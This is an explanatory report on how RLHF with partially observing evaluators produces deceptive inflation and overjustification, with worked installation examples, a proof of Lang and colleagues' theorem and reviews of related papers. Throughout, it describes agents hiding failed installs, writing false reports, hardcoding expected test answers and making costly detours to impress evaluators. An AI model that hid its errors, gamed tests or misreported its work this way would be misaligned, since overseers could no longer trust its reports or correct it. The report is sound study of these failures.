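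The Boltzmann rule shows how this can happen. Suppose someone chooses between two options, and the first is better by either 2 or 8, with equal probability. With β = 1, a person who learns the actual difference picks the better option 88% of the time when it is 2 and almost always when it is 8. Their average gain over always taking the second option is 0.5 × 0.88 × 2 + 0.5 × 8, or about 4.88. A person who knows only that the average difference is 5 picks the better option 99.3% of the time and gains about 4.97.

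An assistant that wants the best result for this person should therefore withhold the exact difference. The benefit is small and depends on the person making more mistakes when the stakes are lower. But it means an AI can withhold information without having the wrong goals.

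## Overjustification

An agent can also raise its score by correcting an evaluator who underrates it. This usually helps both sides, but producing the evidence can cost more than it is worth to the person who sees it. Lang and colleagues call the harmful version overjustification. A policy π exhibits overjustification relative to a reference policy π_ref if

average underestimation error of π < average underestimation error of π_ref, and

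J(π) < J(π_ref)

In other words, the evaluator underrates the runs of π by less on average than those of the reference policy, but π achieves less by the evaluator's own values. In all the examples below, the reference policy is truly optimal.

The paper illustrates the idea with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would give the advisor a better understanding of it but leave no time to plan. Emmons gave Filan a household example, in which a child cleaning the house carries the broom through the living room on every trip because the parents are watching television there. The detour slows the cleaning and disturbs the parents, but it shows them that the child is working.

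Filan compared this to costly signalling in economics, where people prove that they have some good quality by giving something up. Emmons thought the two were similar, except that in economics the sender bears the loss. An overjustifying agent gains from its signal, because its reward is the evaluator's estimate, and the evaluator bears the loss.

### Where the name comes from

In psychology, the overjustification effect is a loss of interest in an enjoyable activity after someone starts to reward it. Edward Deci ran one of the first experiments on it in 1971. Students worked on puzzles in three sessions, and Deci paid some of them in the second. In the third session, which was without pay, these students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students he had never paid. One explanation is that they had come to see the money as their reason for doing the puzzles.

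Lang and colleagues describe their term as a nod to this effect, but the two phenomena share little beyond the name. Deci's students were already interested in the puzzles, and the money could weaken that interest, whereas the agent in the theory has no earlier interest in its task. The students' loss of interest also appeared after the rewards stopped, while an overjustifying agent does worse work to earn its reward.

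### Paying for a longer log

The Python task shows how this happens. As before, Python is worth 1, NumPy adds 5 if it installs and subtracts 1 if it fails, and the default log shows NumPy only if it fails. The agent can also add a `--verbose` flag to make the log report a success in detail. The user would rather not have this long log, so a success with the flag adds only 5 − r. If the log shows that Python is installed but shows nothing about NumPy, the evaluator assigns probability p_D to NumPy having installed quietly and 1 − p_D to the agent never having tried.

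If the installation succeeds with probability p, the three sensible policies compare as follows.

| Policy after installing Python | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 + 5p_D |
| Install NumPy quietly | 6p | p × (1 + 5p_D) |
| Install NumPy with the verbose log | p × (6 − r) | p × (6 − r) |

The quiet installation is the best policy if p is above 1/6. But its J_obs is only p times that of stopping, so naive reward learning never favours it over stopping. A quiet success leaves the same log as stopping, and a failure leaves an error message, so stopping is the safer way to get a log without an error. Trusting the agent more does not help, because that raises the value of the error-free log for both policies.

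Training therefore chooses between stopping and the verbose log. Stopping looks better if 1 + 5p_D is greater than p × (6 − r), which rearranges to

p_D > q, where q = (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, q is 0.3. An evaluator with p_D = 0.1 values stopping at 1.5, the quiet installation at 0.75 and the verbose one at 2.5, so the agent writes the verbose log. Its J is 2.5 instead of 3, because half of its runs succeed and the log lowers the return of each successful run by 1. The average underestimation error falls from 2.25 to 0, so the policy meets both conditions for overjustification.

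The threshold q is higher for more reliable agents. If p is 0.9, q is 0.7, so even a fairly trusting evaluator gets the long logs. The threshold falls if users dislike the logs more, but this does not lead to quiet installations. When r is 4 and p is 0.5, q is 0, and the agent stops after Python however little the evaluator trusts it.

Lang and colleagues ran simulated training ten times with a p_D of 0.1 and an r of 1, and each run ended with the agent writing the verbose log. They then varied p_D and r while keeping p at 0.5, and the policy switched where the formula predicts, except in the four mismatches described earlier. In all four, the agent wrote the verbose log instead of stopping, so the simulated agents overjustified slightly more often than predicted.

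This kind of overjustification would be hard to find by auditing the agent's runs. An auditor who compared the logs with the machine would find that every log was accurate and that the evaluator had valued every run correctly. The auditor would see the loss only by comparing these runs with the quiet installation, which the trained agent never chooses.

### A doomed installation in plain view

The CUDA task can produce a much larger loss. If the CUDA installation succeeds with probability below 1/3, the best policy is to install the driver and stop, which gives a return of 1. Naive reward learning never selects this policy if the CUDA installation has any chance of working.

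To see why, compare stopping with trying to install CUDA and hiding any error. The hidden attempt succeeds with probability p, which gives a visible return of 11. If it fails, it leaves the same silent log as stopping, which the evaluator values at 1 − p_H × (5 + r), where p_H is their suspicion that the log conceals a failure. The hidden attempt therefore looks better than stopping by

p × (11 − value of the silent log) = p × (10 + p_H × (5 + r))

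This is always positive. The agent logs its errors if p_H is above 5 / (5 + r), the same threshold as before, and hides them if p_H is below it. The table shows the results for a success chance of 0.1, p_H = 0.9 and r = 1.

| Policy after installing the driver | J | J_obs | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |
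| Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator is so suspicious of silent logs that they rate attempting the installation above stopping, even though the attempt visibly fails nine times out of ten. The agent therefore makes the attempt, and the user loses 3.5 on average. All ten simulated training runs with these settings produced this policy.

A more trusting evaluator would do worse. If p_H is 0.5, the agent hides its errors and J is −3.4. Filan suggested in the interview that evaluators who prefer overjustification to deceptive inflation might want to be a little paranoid. That is right here, although distrust recovers only 0.9 of the 4.4 lost to the hiding policy. Distrust works better in the Python task, where J is 2.5 with a distrustful evaluator and 1 with a trusting one.

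### Detours that prove something

An agent can also give up some reward to show that it did no harm. The paper's appendix includes an abstract example, which we can picture as a robot returning to its charging station. Suppose each step at the station is worth 1, and going straight there earns 3. The robot could also pass through a room where it would do 10 worth of damage, for a total of −8. The evaluator has no camera in the room or at the station, so the two routes look the same. If they seem equally likely, the evaluator values either one at −2.5. A longer route past a hallway camera earns only 2 but proves that the robot stayed out of the room, so training favours it.

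In another appendix example, the reverse of the corrupted database, the agent accepts a lower return to reveal good luck that it did not cause. Suppose that on a normal day the agent restarts a database, which interrupts service and lowers the return by 2. On a lucky day, someone has already upgraded the database, which adds 10 to the return and makes the restart unnecessary. The agent only has to register the upgrade, which appears in the log as one step, exactly like a restart.

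An evaluator who sees one step and finds the two explanations equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. If the agent restarts the upgraded database anyway, the log shows two steps, which never happens on a normal day, so the evaluator correctly values the run at 8. Training therefore favours the pointless restart, although leaving the database alone would have been worth 10. As with the corrupted database, the incentive disappears if evaluators can leave out what the agent inherited, because they would then value the restart at −2 and the single step at −1.

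### Policies that justify nothing

Some policies meet the definition of overjustification even though the agent does nothing to justify its behaviour. In the Python task with a p_D of 0.9, the agent stops after Python and lets the evaluator believe that NumPy is probably installed too. Lang and colleagues' results table marks this policy as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The evaluator values a quiet success at 5.5 instead of 6, so the quiet installation, which succeeds half the time, has an underestimation error of 0.25. An agent that never installs NumPy has no successes for the evaluator to underrate, so its underestimation error is 0. Its J is also 2 lower than that of the quiet installation, so it meets both conditions.

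Even an agent that suppresses its error messages can meet the definition of overjustification as written. In the CUDA task with a success chance of 0.1, p_H = 0.5 and r = 1, the hiding policy lowers the underestimation error from 3 to 0 and J from 1 to −3.4. The paper discusses this policy only as deceptive inflation.

The definition also has no condition on how good the policy looks to evaluators. An agent that tries to install CUDA without the driver and logs the resulting error counts as overjustifying relative to one that installs the driver and stops, because evaluators cannot underrate such a visible failure. Requiring the policy's J_obs to be at least as high as the reference policy's would exclude this case, but not the case of skipping NumPy, which looks better than installing it.

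One way to exclude that case too is to compare the lost value with the rise in overestimation. A policy would count as overjustifying only if it also met this condition:

rise in average overestimation error < loss in J

If this holds, overestimation alone cannot explain why the worse policy looks at least as good as the reference, so a fall in underestimation must also have contributed. The next table applies the test to four policies that training selects.

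| Policy | Loss in J | Rise in overestimation | Fall in underestimation | Still overjustification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose NumPy log, p_D = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Visible CUDA attempt, p_H = 0.9 | 3.5 | 0 | 5.4 | Yes |
| NumPy skipped, p_D = 0.9 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Hidden CUDA attempt, p_H = 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3 | Yes |

The hidden CUDA attempt still counts as overjustification under the narrower definition. Even with its failures overrated, the attempt has a J_obs of only −0.7, which is less than the 1 that stopping is really worth. Training selects it because the evaluator also underrates stopping, at −2. An evaluator with no suspicion would value stopping correctly but would value the hidden attempt at 2. Overestimation alone would then explain why training selects the attempt, so it would no longer count as overjustification. The paper's theorem would also hold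 under the narrower definition, since a wrongly selected policy that fails the new condition must raise overestimation and so counts as deceptive inflation.

But even this version covers more than effort spent on justification. A programmer who fixes visible typos instead of an invisible security hole could meet it without writing any extra explanation. To isolate that effort, we would need to hold the result of the task fixed and measure only the effort the agent puts into showing it. The verbose NumPy log would pass this test, because the user ends up with the same software and a worse log. The doomed CUDA attempt would not, although Lang and colleagues call it "quintessential" overjustification. The test would also need a way to separate the result from the evidence for it, which the model's reward function does not provide. The original definition is therefore better understood as covering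 value lost while the evaluator's underestimation falls, whatever the agent did to cause this.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop the distinction between the two faults in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They restate the result using a single gap, J_obs − J, and define a policy's "deceptive advantage" as its gap minus the optimal policy's gap. With a p_D of 0.1, the gap is 0 for the verbose NumPy installation and −2.25 for the quiet one, which is optimal. The verbose agent therefore has a deceptive advantage of 2.25, even though the evaluator judges all its runs correctly.

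As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose training a monitor to find deception in the full trajectory. The agent loses reward when a separate verifier confirms what the monitor found. This could deter an agent from hiding errors. But a verbose log contains nothing deceptive, so even a perfect monitor would not lower the log's score, and the agent would still prefer the verbose installation to the quiet one.

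### When reporting is worth its cost

Whether a detailed report counts as overjustification depends on what the evaluator values. The Python example assumes that the user gains nothing from confirmation that NumPy is installed. Suppose instead that the user has to check by hand after a quiet success, which lowers the reward by 2. A quiet success then adds 3 instead of 5, while a verbose one still adds 4 if r is 1. Verbose logging becomes the best policy, so it is no longer overjustification. The same applies to a language model that makes its answers longer so that people can check them.

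J also measures only the value of a single run. Filan pointed out that someone designing the next version of an agent might be glad that the current one works to show what it is doing. Emmons described overjustification as a trade-off between doing the task well and keeping people informed, rather than as a new danger. Emmons also saw something hopeful in it, because the training that rewards an agent for hiding its failures also rewards it for revealing its real successes.

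Emmons sees overjustification partly as a drawback people accept because they refuse to trust an agent blindly. It may also be part of how the agent learns what people want, since they can't give accurate feedback on work they can't see. An agent might reasonably put more effort into showing its work early in training, when it still has a lot to learn from that feedback.

The amount of reward an agent must give up to prove its good behaviour also depends on which actions are available. In the CUDA task, the agent gives up 3.5 to show that it is not hiding a failed installation. Logging every attempted command would show the same thing with almost no loss of reward, as long as the agent could not suppress the log entries, but the example does not include such logging.

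## Why one or the other must occur, and what the proof assumes

Whenever naive reward learning chose a worse policy in these examples, that policy showed deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Theorem 4.5, the main theorem of Lang and colleagues, proves that this holds in general. It assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same trajectory always leaves the same trace. Let Π* be the set of truly optimal policies, which maximise J, and let Π_obs be the set of policies that maximise J_obs. The theorem is:

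If π* is in Π* but not in Π_obs, and π_obs is in Π_obs but not in Π*, then π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation or overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

If training selects a worse policy over the best one, the evaluator either overrates the selected policy by more than they would overrate the best one, or underrates it by less.

### The proof

Write E⁺ and E⁻ for a policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors. The proof takes five lines.

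1. J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*), because π_obs maximises J_obs and π* does not.
2. J(π*) > J(π_obs), because π* maximises J and π_obs does not.
3. Both differences are positive, so their sum is too: (J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)) + (J(π*) − J(π_obs)) > 0.
4. The same four terms in another order give (J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)) − (J_obs(π*) − J(π*)) > 0.
5. For every policy J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻, so (E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)) + (E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)) > 0.

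The first bracket in line 5 is the rise in overestimation and the second is the fall in underestimation. Their sum can be positive only if at least one of them is positive. If overestimation rises, line 1 supplies the other condition for deceptive inflation. If underestimation falls, line 2 supplies the other condition for overjustification.

Only lines 1 and 2 involve optimal policies. The rest of the argument works for any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, and Lang and colleagues state this more general version as a lemma. The lemma also shows how far the reference policy can vary. Filan asked whether the theorem would hold if the reference policy were not optimal. Emmons thought it would not, and Filan suggested finding a small counterexample as an exercise.

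In the CUDA task, for example, training selects the policy that hides errors when p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 and r = 1. This policy has a J of 3 and an overestimation error of 1.5. If the reference policy tries CUDA without the driver and hides the failure, it has a J of −6 and an overestimation error of 3. The selected policy then has a higher J and a lower overestimation error than the reference. It therefore meets the definition of neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification, even though it is not optimal.

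### How large the errors must be

Line 5 becomes more informative with the actual amounts in it:

rise in overestimation + fall in underestimation = regret + gain in J_obs

Regret is the true return lost by using a policy instead of the best one, J(π*) − J(π_obs). Training never selects a policy that looks worse than the best one, so the gain in J_obs is at least zero. The rise in overestimation error plus the fall in underestimation error is therefore at least as large as the regret. Li and colleagues state the result in this form. In the CUDA example, the hiding policy has a regret of 0.5, and compared with the honest policy its J_obs is higher by 1 and its overestimation error by 1.5. For the doomed installation in plain view, the regret is 3.5, the gain in J_obs is 1.9 and the fall in underestimation error is 5.4.

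Dropping the terms that can only lower the left-hand side gives a ceiling on the loss:

regret ≤ E⁺(π_obs) + E⁻(π*)

A policy's regret is therefore at most the amount by which evaluators overrate it plus the amount by which they would underrate the best policy. A developer can estimate the first term by auditing the trained agent's runs. The second term is harder to estimate because it depends on the best policy, which may not be available to anyone. For the verbose NumPy installation, the first term is 0, so the bound on regret is 2.25, the amount by which the evaluator would underrate the quiet installation.

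### When two policies look equally good

The theorem requires that π* not maximise J_obs. To see why, suppose an agent has two actions that produce the same observation. The first is worth 1 and the second 0, and the evaluator is certain that the agent took the first.

| Action | J | J_obs | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

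Both actions maximise J_obs, so naive reward learning may select the worse one. That action does not count as overjustification, because the underestimation error is 0 either way. Whether it counts as deceptive inflation depends on whether a policy must look better than the reference or only as good. This report has so far required only the latter, which made no difference in earlier examples. Lang and colleagues require the policy to look better, with J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). Under their definition, the worse action meets neither condition for a fault, even though the evaluator is completely wrong about it.

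The main theorem excludes this case because the better action belongs to Π_obs. Theorem D.3, a second wording in the appendix, requires only that π_obs not be truly optimal, and the tie is a counterexample to it. The proof of Theorem D.3 starts from J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π*) but later uses the strict inequality. Allowing ties in the definition of deceptive inflation would fix the theorem.

This exception is narrow because it can arise only when the evaluator never underrates the best policy. If the evaluator gives the better action a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, both actions appear to be worth 0.9. The evaluator then underrates the better action by 0.1 and does not underrate the worse one, so choosing the worse action counts as overjustification.

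Ties may be common, because any two trajectories with the same observation get the same score. When training penalises moving away from a starting model, the outcome of a tie depends on that model. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, gives the formula for the ideal result of such training, in which two outputs with equal learned rewards keep the relative odds they had under the starting model. If the starting model takes the worse action in 30% of runs, the trained model will too, and will lose an average of 0.3 per run however many comparisons are collected.

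### Whether the theorem adds anything to the identity

Because the proof is so short, one could object that the theorem merely restates the error identity. A policy that looks better than another but is worse must have a larger gap between appearance and value, and by definition that gap grows only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The theorem doesn't determine which of these happens or how large the change is. It also doesn't show that training goes wrong, which is one of its assumptions.

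The objection is right about the algebra, but the claim about the world comes from Proposition 4.1, which establishes that naive reward learning maximises J_obs. Without that result, there would be no reason to expect the two numbers in the identity to diverge.

The theorem is also useful for diagnosis. A developer might find that a trained agent does worse than an alternative that evaluators rate lower, but that evaluators don't overrate the agent more than they overrate the alternative. The evaluators must then be underrating the alternative, which a search for deception alone would miss.

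The regret form partly answers the question of size. It also shows that naive reward learning always selects the best policy if that policy beats every alternative by at least 2, and E⁺ for any alternative plus E⁻ for the best policy is always less than 2. For particular tasks, thresholds such as p_H < 5 / (5 + r) determine which fault occurs, but no general rule does, because the answer depends on the evaluator's beliefs.

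Emmons and Filan also noticed that the trade-off does not depend on RLHF. Emmons's intuition was that it arises in any process that maximises how good people believe the world to be. Filan added that no AI needs to maximise anything, since people who pick whatever looks best to them can have the same problem. An example would be a company that chose between two finished agents by watching demonstrations.

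The two categories are exhaustive partly because they are broad. If overjustification covered only effort to impress the evaluator, some bad policies would fall into neither.

### Observations that vary at random

Since the algebra holds for any two policies, the assumptions matter mostly for the claim that training maximises J_obs. Deterministic observations allow the learner to work backwards from choices to observation returns. Suppose instead that the evaluator sees a few randomly chosen screenshots from each run. Run A yields an impressive sample, worth 12 in the evaluator's eyes, 40% of the time, and otherwise a sample that looks worth 0. It looks like 4.8 on average. Run B always looks like 4. With β at 1, the evaluator prefers A with probability

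0.4 × 0.9997 + 0.6 × 0.018 = 0.41

The learner converts 41% into a difference of −0.36 and scores A below B, although A looks better by 0.8 on average. The error arises because it takes the logarithm of an average instead of averaging the logarithms, which would give the right answer. Lang and colleagues point out in a footnote that their derivation fails here for this reason.

The inferred differences are also inconsistent with each other. If run C always appears to be worth 0, the evaluator prefers A to C 70% of the time, which implies a difference of 0.85, and prefers B to C 98% of the time, which implies a difference of 4. Together, these comparisons put A about 3.15 below B, but the direct comparison put it 0.36 below. No set of scores fits all three results, so the reward model's fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

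The theorem still applies to any policy that maximises J_obs, with G_obs averaged over the possible observations, but it no longer describes what naive training produces. Numerical ratings would avoid the problem if evaluators reported their actual estimates, because a run's average rating would then equal its observation return.

### Comparisons that do not cover everything

With unlimited comparisons of all trajectories, the reward model's training data covers everything the agent might do. In practice, researchers collect comparisons of what an earlier version of the agent did, and the model has to extrapolate to the rest. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even with unlimited comparisons of this kind and unlimited training, the policy may not converge to the best one. A reward model that can't represent the evaluator's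 preferences perfectly will fit them best for the behaviour in its training data. As training changes the agent's behaviour, that fit is no longer the best one for what the agent now does.

The resulting policy can be bad without looking good to anyone, which is a fault outside the theorem. A weaker version of the result survives. If J_obs(π_obs) falls short of J_obs(π*) by at most ε, the algebra gives

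rise in overestimation + fall in underestimation ≥ regret − ε

A loss larger than ε must still involve a change in the evaluator's errors. However, the policy may not meet the formal definition of deceptive inflation, because it no longer has to look better than the best policy.

Imperfect fitting could also be an advantage. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats naive RLHF as a learner with a mistaken model of the evaluator's beliefs and confirms that such a learner infers G_obs. It compares this with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and hope that its existing tendencies lead it to the right answers anyway. Similarly, a reward model that learned from clear cases might generalise to G on unclear ones. With unlimited comparisons of every trajectory, no unseen cases would remain,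 and a model that fitted all the comparisons would have to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes.

Lang and colleagues also assume that the agent sees every state. The proof still holds without this assumption, as long as π* and π_obs are each the best among the policies the agent can follow. But a limited view creates new errors for the learner. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has to infer hidden states with an approximate model. They bound the error in the learned reward by three terms. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as they accumulate. The second comes from errors in the learner's model of the world, which more comparisons do not correct. The third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable.

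Zolnouri and Cayci's guarantee requires the influence of the environment's past states to fade fairly quickly, so that mistaken beliefs fade too. The condition is (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1, where κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action in two different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from two states overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1. Software installation fits this condition poorly because a broken installation stays broken. When κ_P is close to 0, the left-hand side is about 1 or more whatever κ_Φ is, so the guarantee does not apply. Their theory also has no evaluator whom the agent can mislead, so it complements the theorem instead of extending it.

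### Training that stays near its starting model

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula in *GARDO* implies that training with this penalty ideally multiplies the starting odds between two options by exp(difference in learned reward / λ), where λ is again the strength of the penalty. In the CUDA example, hiding errors scores 4.5 and logging them scores 3.5. If the starting model hides errors 1% of the time, training raises this to about 3% when λ is 1, 60% when λ is 0.2 and more than 99% when λ is 0.1.

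The KL penalty affects how far the agent moves towards hiding errors but not the direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about wrong rewards in general, calling the penalty a last-resort hedge that does not repair the reward. It adds that some recent large training runs have succeeded without the penalty. The penalty also relies on a good starting model. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strict penalty around a poor starting model holds the agent back, while a loose one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

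A version of the theorem holds for penalised training if both policies face the same penalty, so that π_obs maximises J_obs minus the penalty and the reference policy maximises J minus the penalty. Lines 1 and 2 of the proof then apply to the penalised objectives, and adding them cancels the penalty terms, which leaves line 5 as before. If the two policies differ, overestimation must be higher or underestimation lower under π_obs. But the other half of each definition then holds only for the penalised scores, so a policy could raise overestimation without having a higher J_obs.

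Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how rare very large reward errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are extremely rare, loosening the penalty produces truly better policies. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn unlimited reward while achieving no more than the starting model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

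An evaluator's partial view is unlikely to produce the extreme case by itself. The observation return is an average of true returns, so it can't exceed the highest possible true return. A policy could earn unlimited reward this way only if the task's true returns had no upper limit.

### Evaluators who choose differently

Real people do not follow the Boltzmann rule. Emmons agreed with Filan that assuming they do is generous to RLHF, but the two faults occur even with this assumption. The form of the rule matters only when outcomes are uncertain. If the agent can bring about any trajectory, training picks the one that evaluators rank highest, so any rule that preserves the ranking leads to the same policy. For uncertain outcomes, Filan suggested asking people to choose between gambles, such as a certain result or a chance of a better one. Their choices would show how strong their preferences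 are without relying on the pattern of their mistakes.

Example D.4 in Lang and colleagues' appendix shows that sometimes no change in how evaluators choose between observations can fix naive training. The example's only assumption about the choices is that the probabilities of preferring one observation and preferring the other add up to 1. In a coding version of this abstract example, a program fails a test, and the evaluator sees only whether the test passes once the agent has finished.

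| Action | What happens | Test result | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bug | The program stays broken | Fails | 2 |
| Write the expected answer into the code | The program stays broken | Passes | 0 |
| Attempt a real repair | Works 90% of the time (worth 10), otherwise leaves the bug (worth 2) | Passes 90% of the time | 9.2 |

The real repair is by far the best action, but training never favours it. If evaluators' choices give a pass a higher score than a failure, writing in the answer scores higher on average than the repair, because it passes every time. If they give a failure the higher score, leaving the bug scores higher on average, because it fails every time. If the two scores are equal, all three actions tie. This holds whether the evaluator is strict, lenient or strategic, because the reward model still has only two scores to assign. The quiet NumPy installation loses to stopping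 for a similar reason.

Some newer methods avoid the Boltzmann rule. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one of these, Nash learning from human feedback, in which two policies compete to produce the preferred output. The method makes no assumption about the structure of preferences, but it would also fail in this task. If evaluators prefer a pass, the policy that writes in the answer beats the one that attempts a repair, and it does at least as well against any other opponent.

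The KL penalty helps here because the repair scores only slightly less than writing in the answer. If a pass scores 5 more than a failure, the difference is only 0.5 on average. If the starting model attempts the repair 95% of the time and writes in the answer the other 5%, training with λ at 1 lowers the share of repairs only to 92%. With λ at 0.05, it falls to about 0.1%. Example D.4 therefore applies to strong optimisation. Under weak optimisation, a well-behaved starting model can preserve an action that the reward does not favour.

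### Evaluators who know the policy

The theorem's J_obs uses one fixed belief for each observation. Proposition D.1 in the same appendix proves that J_obs would equal J if the evaluator instead knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about it and the environment. Naive training then could not raise J_obs without raising J.

The proof depends on a property of Bayesian updating. Averaged over all the observations a policy produces, the evaluator's beliefs about what happened match what the policy does. In the CUDA task, an evaluator who knows that the agent hides its failures values every silent log at −5. If half of the runs fail, the average is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is the policy's true J.

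This evaluator's beliefs change with the policy under consideration, which a reward model can't reproduce. If the agent stopped after the driver instead, the silent log would be worth 1, but a reward model fitted to one set of comparisons has to give that log the same value under every policy.

Retraining the reward model in rounds, with evaluators who have learned how the latest agent behaves, can avoid this in the CUDA task when the installation succeeds half the time. In the first round, evaluators with a p_H of 0.5 get an agent that hides its errors. Once they discover this, they raise p_H to 1, and the second round produces the honest agent. That agent leaves no silent logs, so the honest policy stays in place as long as the evaluators remain suspicious. If the agent's good record leads them to relax and p_H falls below 5/6, the next round produces an agent that hides its errors again.

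When the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, retraining fails because no value of p_H leads training to select the best policy, which is to stop after the driver. If evaluators are suspicious, training selects a policy that attempts the installation in full view, even though the attempt usually fails. Evaluators judge every run of this policy correctly, so J_obs equals J for it and another round of retraining changes nothing. Having accurate beliefs about the current agent does not ensure that evaluators would accurately score an agent that behaves differently.

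Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training on small language models. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. The gap between learned and true reward tended to shrink, but the improvement tailed off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

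The experiment's simulated evaluator was a larger reward model whose scores also served as the truth, so no answer could fool it. The experiment shows that retraining helps when the comparisons don't cover everything, but it doesn't test whether retraining helps when evaluators see only part of the behaviour. For such evaluators, combining old and new data could make things worse, because the older comparisons reflect beliefs about an agent that has since changed. In the CUDA example with an even chance of success, evaluators prefer a hidden failure to a logged one 88% of the time in the first round and 27% in the second. Pooling the two rounds equally gives 57%, which still favours hiding the failure.

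In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that influencing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In one of their examples, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly and disastrous for one that doesn't, so an evaluator who overestimates the car's ability teaches it to take the cliff road when the longer one would be better.

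They also prove a bound on how much return the final policy loses when the evaluator's belief differs from an ideal one. The ideal belief is about the best agent that training could produce from the available comparisons. That agent may be neither the current agent nor a perfect one. These evaluators see each clip in full and are uncertain about what the agent would do next, whereas Lang and colleagues' evaluators are uncertain about what it has already done. But choosing evaluators' beliefs deliberately would require a way to change them, and the human study suggests that a briefing can do this.

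### Agents that write their own reports

In the model, observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent can influence what the evaluator sees but can't address them directly. This excludes, for example, an AI that manages someone's money and tells them the money is growing when it is shrinking. Lang and colleagues described this in 2024 as a speculative possibility, but coding agents now routinely finish a task with a written summary of what they did.

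Formally, the assumption is easy to relax. If the state includes everything the agent has written, a report is part of the state that the evaluator can see, and the theorem applies as before. But reports give the agent an easy way to change the evaluator's mind, because a false report can provide evidence that nothing failed, while with only the log the agent could just remove evidence of a failure. Suppose the agent hides a failed CUDA installation and then writes that it never tried to install CUDA. If this lowers the evaluator's suspicion from 0.5 to 0.1, the observation return rises from −2 to 0.4, while the true return stays at −5.

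*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* relaxes the assumption more directly by letting the assistant's actions affect what the person observes. An action interferes if some other action would have given the person a more informative signal about the state. This definition fits hiding an error well, but a false report added to the full log would remove no information. It would cause harm because the evaluator trusted it.

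### More than one evaluator

Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator whose values never change. They justify this by noting that companies often give evaluators written guidelines. Guidelines may bring evaluators' values closer together, but two evaluators who want the same thing can still differ in how much hidden failure they suspect.

Suppose half the evaluators in the CUDA task have a p_H of 0.1 and half have a p_H of 1. A hidden failure looks better than a logged one by 4.4 to the first group and worse by 1 to the second, so the average difference is 1.7. The first group prefers the hidden failure 99% of the time and the second 27%. When their answers are pooled, the rate is 63%, from which a learner infers a difference of about 0.5 rather than 1.7. The same error occurs with random observations, where the learner also takes the logarithm of an average. The exact link between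 training and J_obs therefore no longer holds, even when all evaluators have the same values and read the same log.

An evaluator whose standards vary from day to day would cause a similar problem. Zolnouri and Cayci contrast their model with one by Kausik and colleagues (2024), in which feedback also depends on the evaluator's hidden internal state.

If evaluators want different things, there is no single true objective J, and someone has to decide how to combine their values before any policy can be called optimal. Evaluators may then misstate their preferences to influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes an algorithm that takes the median of the evaluators' estimated values on each feature of the agent's behaviour. An evaluator who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions,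 answering honestly is each evaluator's best strategy. The median protects against misreported preferences, but if all the evaluators read the same log and it omits a failure, none of them can report that failure.

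## Evidence from trained language models

In the CUDA and Python tasks, we know the true return of every run and exactly what the evaluator believes. With a real language model and human evaluators, researchers have to measure both.

### What a test has to measure

A test has to compare the model's true performance with the evaluators' estimate of it, both before and after training. True performance has to be measured independently of those evaluators, for example by a full set of software tests or by experts with unlimited time. The simplest case is a task where each answer is right or wrong and the evaluator approves or rejects it. As in the earlier example with 100 answers, J is the share of answers that are right and J_obs is the share that evaluators approve. The overestimation error is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, and the underestimation error is the share that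 are right but rejected.

Even if a study doesn't report these two errors, its other figures may determine how they changed. Every mistaken judgement is one or the other, so the two errors add up to the evaluators' error rate. By the identity, their difference is approval minus correctness. Therefore

change in overestimation = ½ × (change in error rate + change in approval − change in correctness)

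change in underestimation = ½ × (change in error rate − change in approval + change in correctness)

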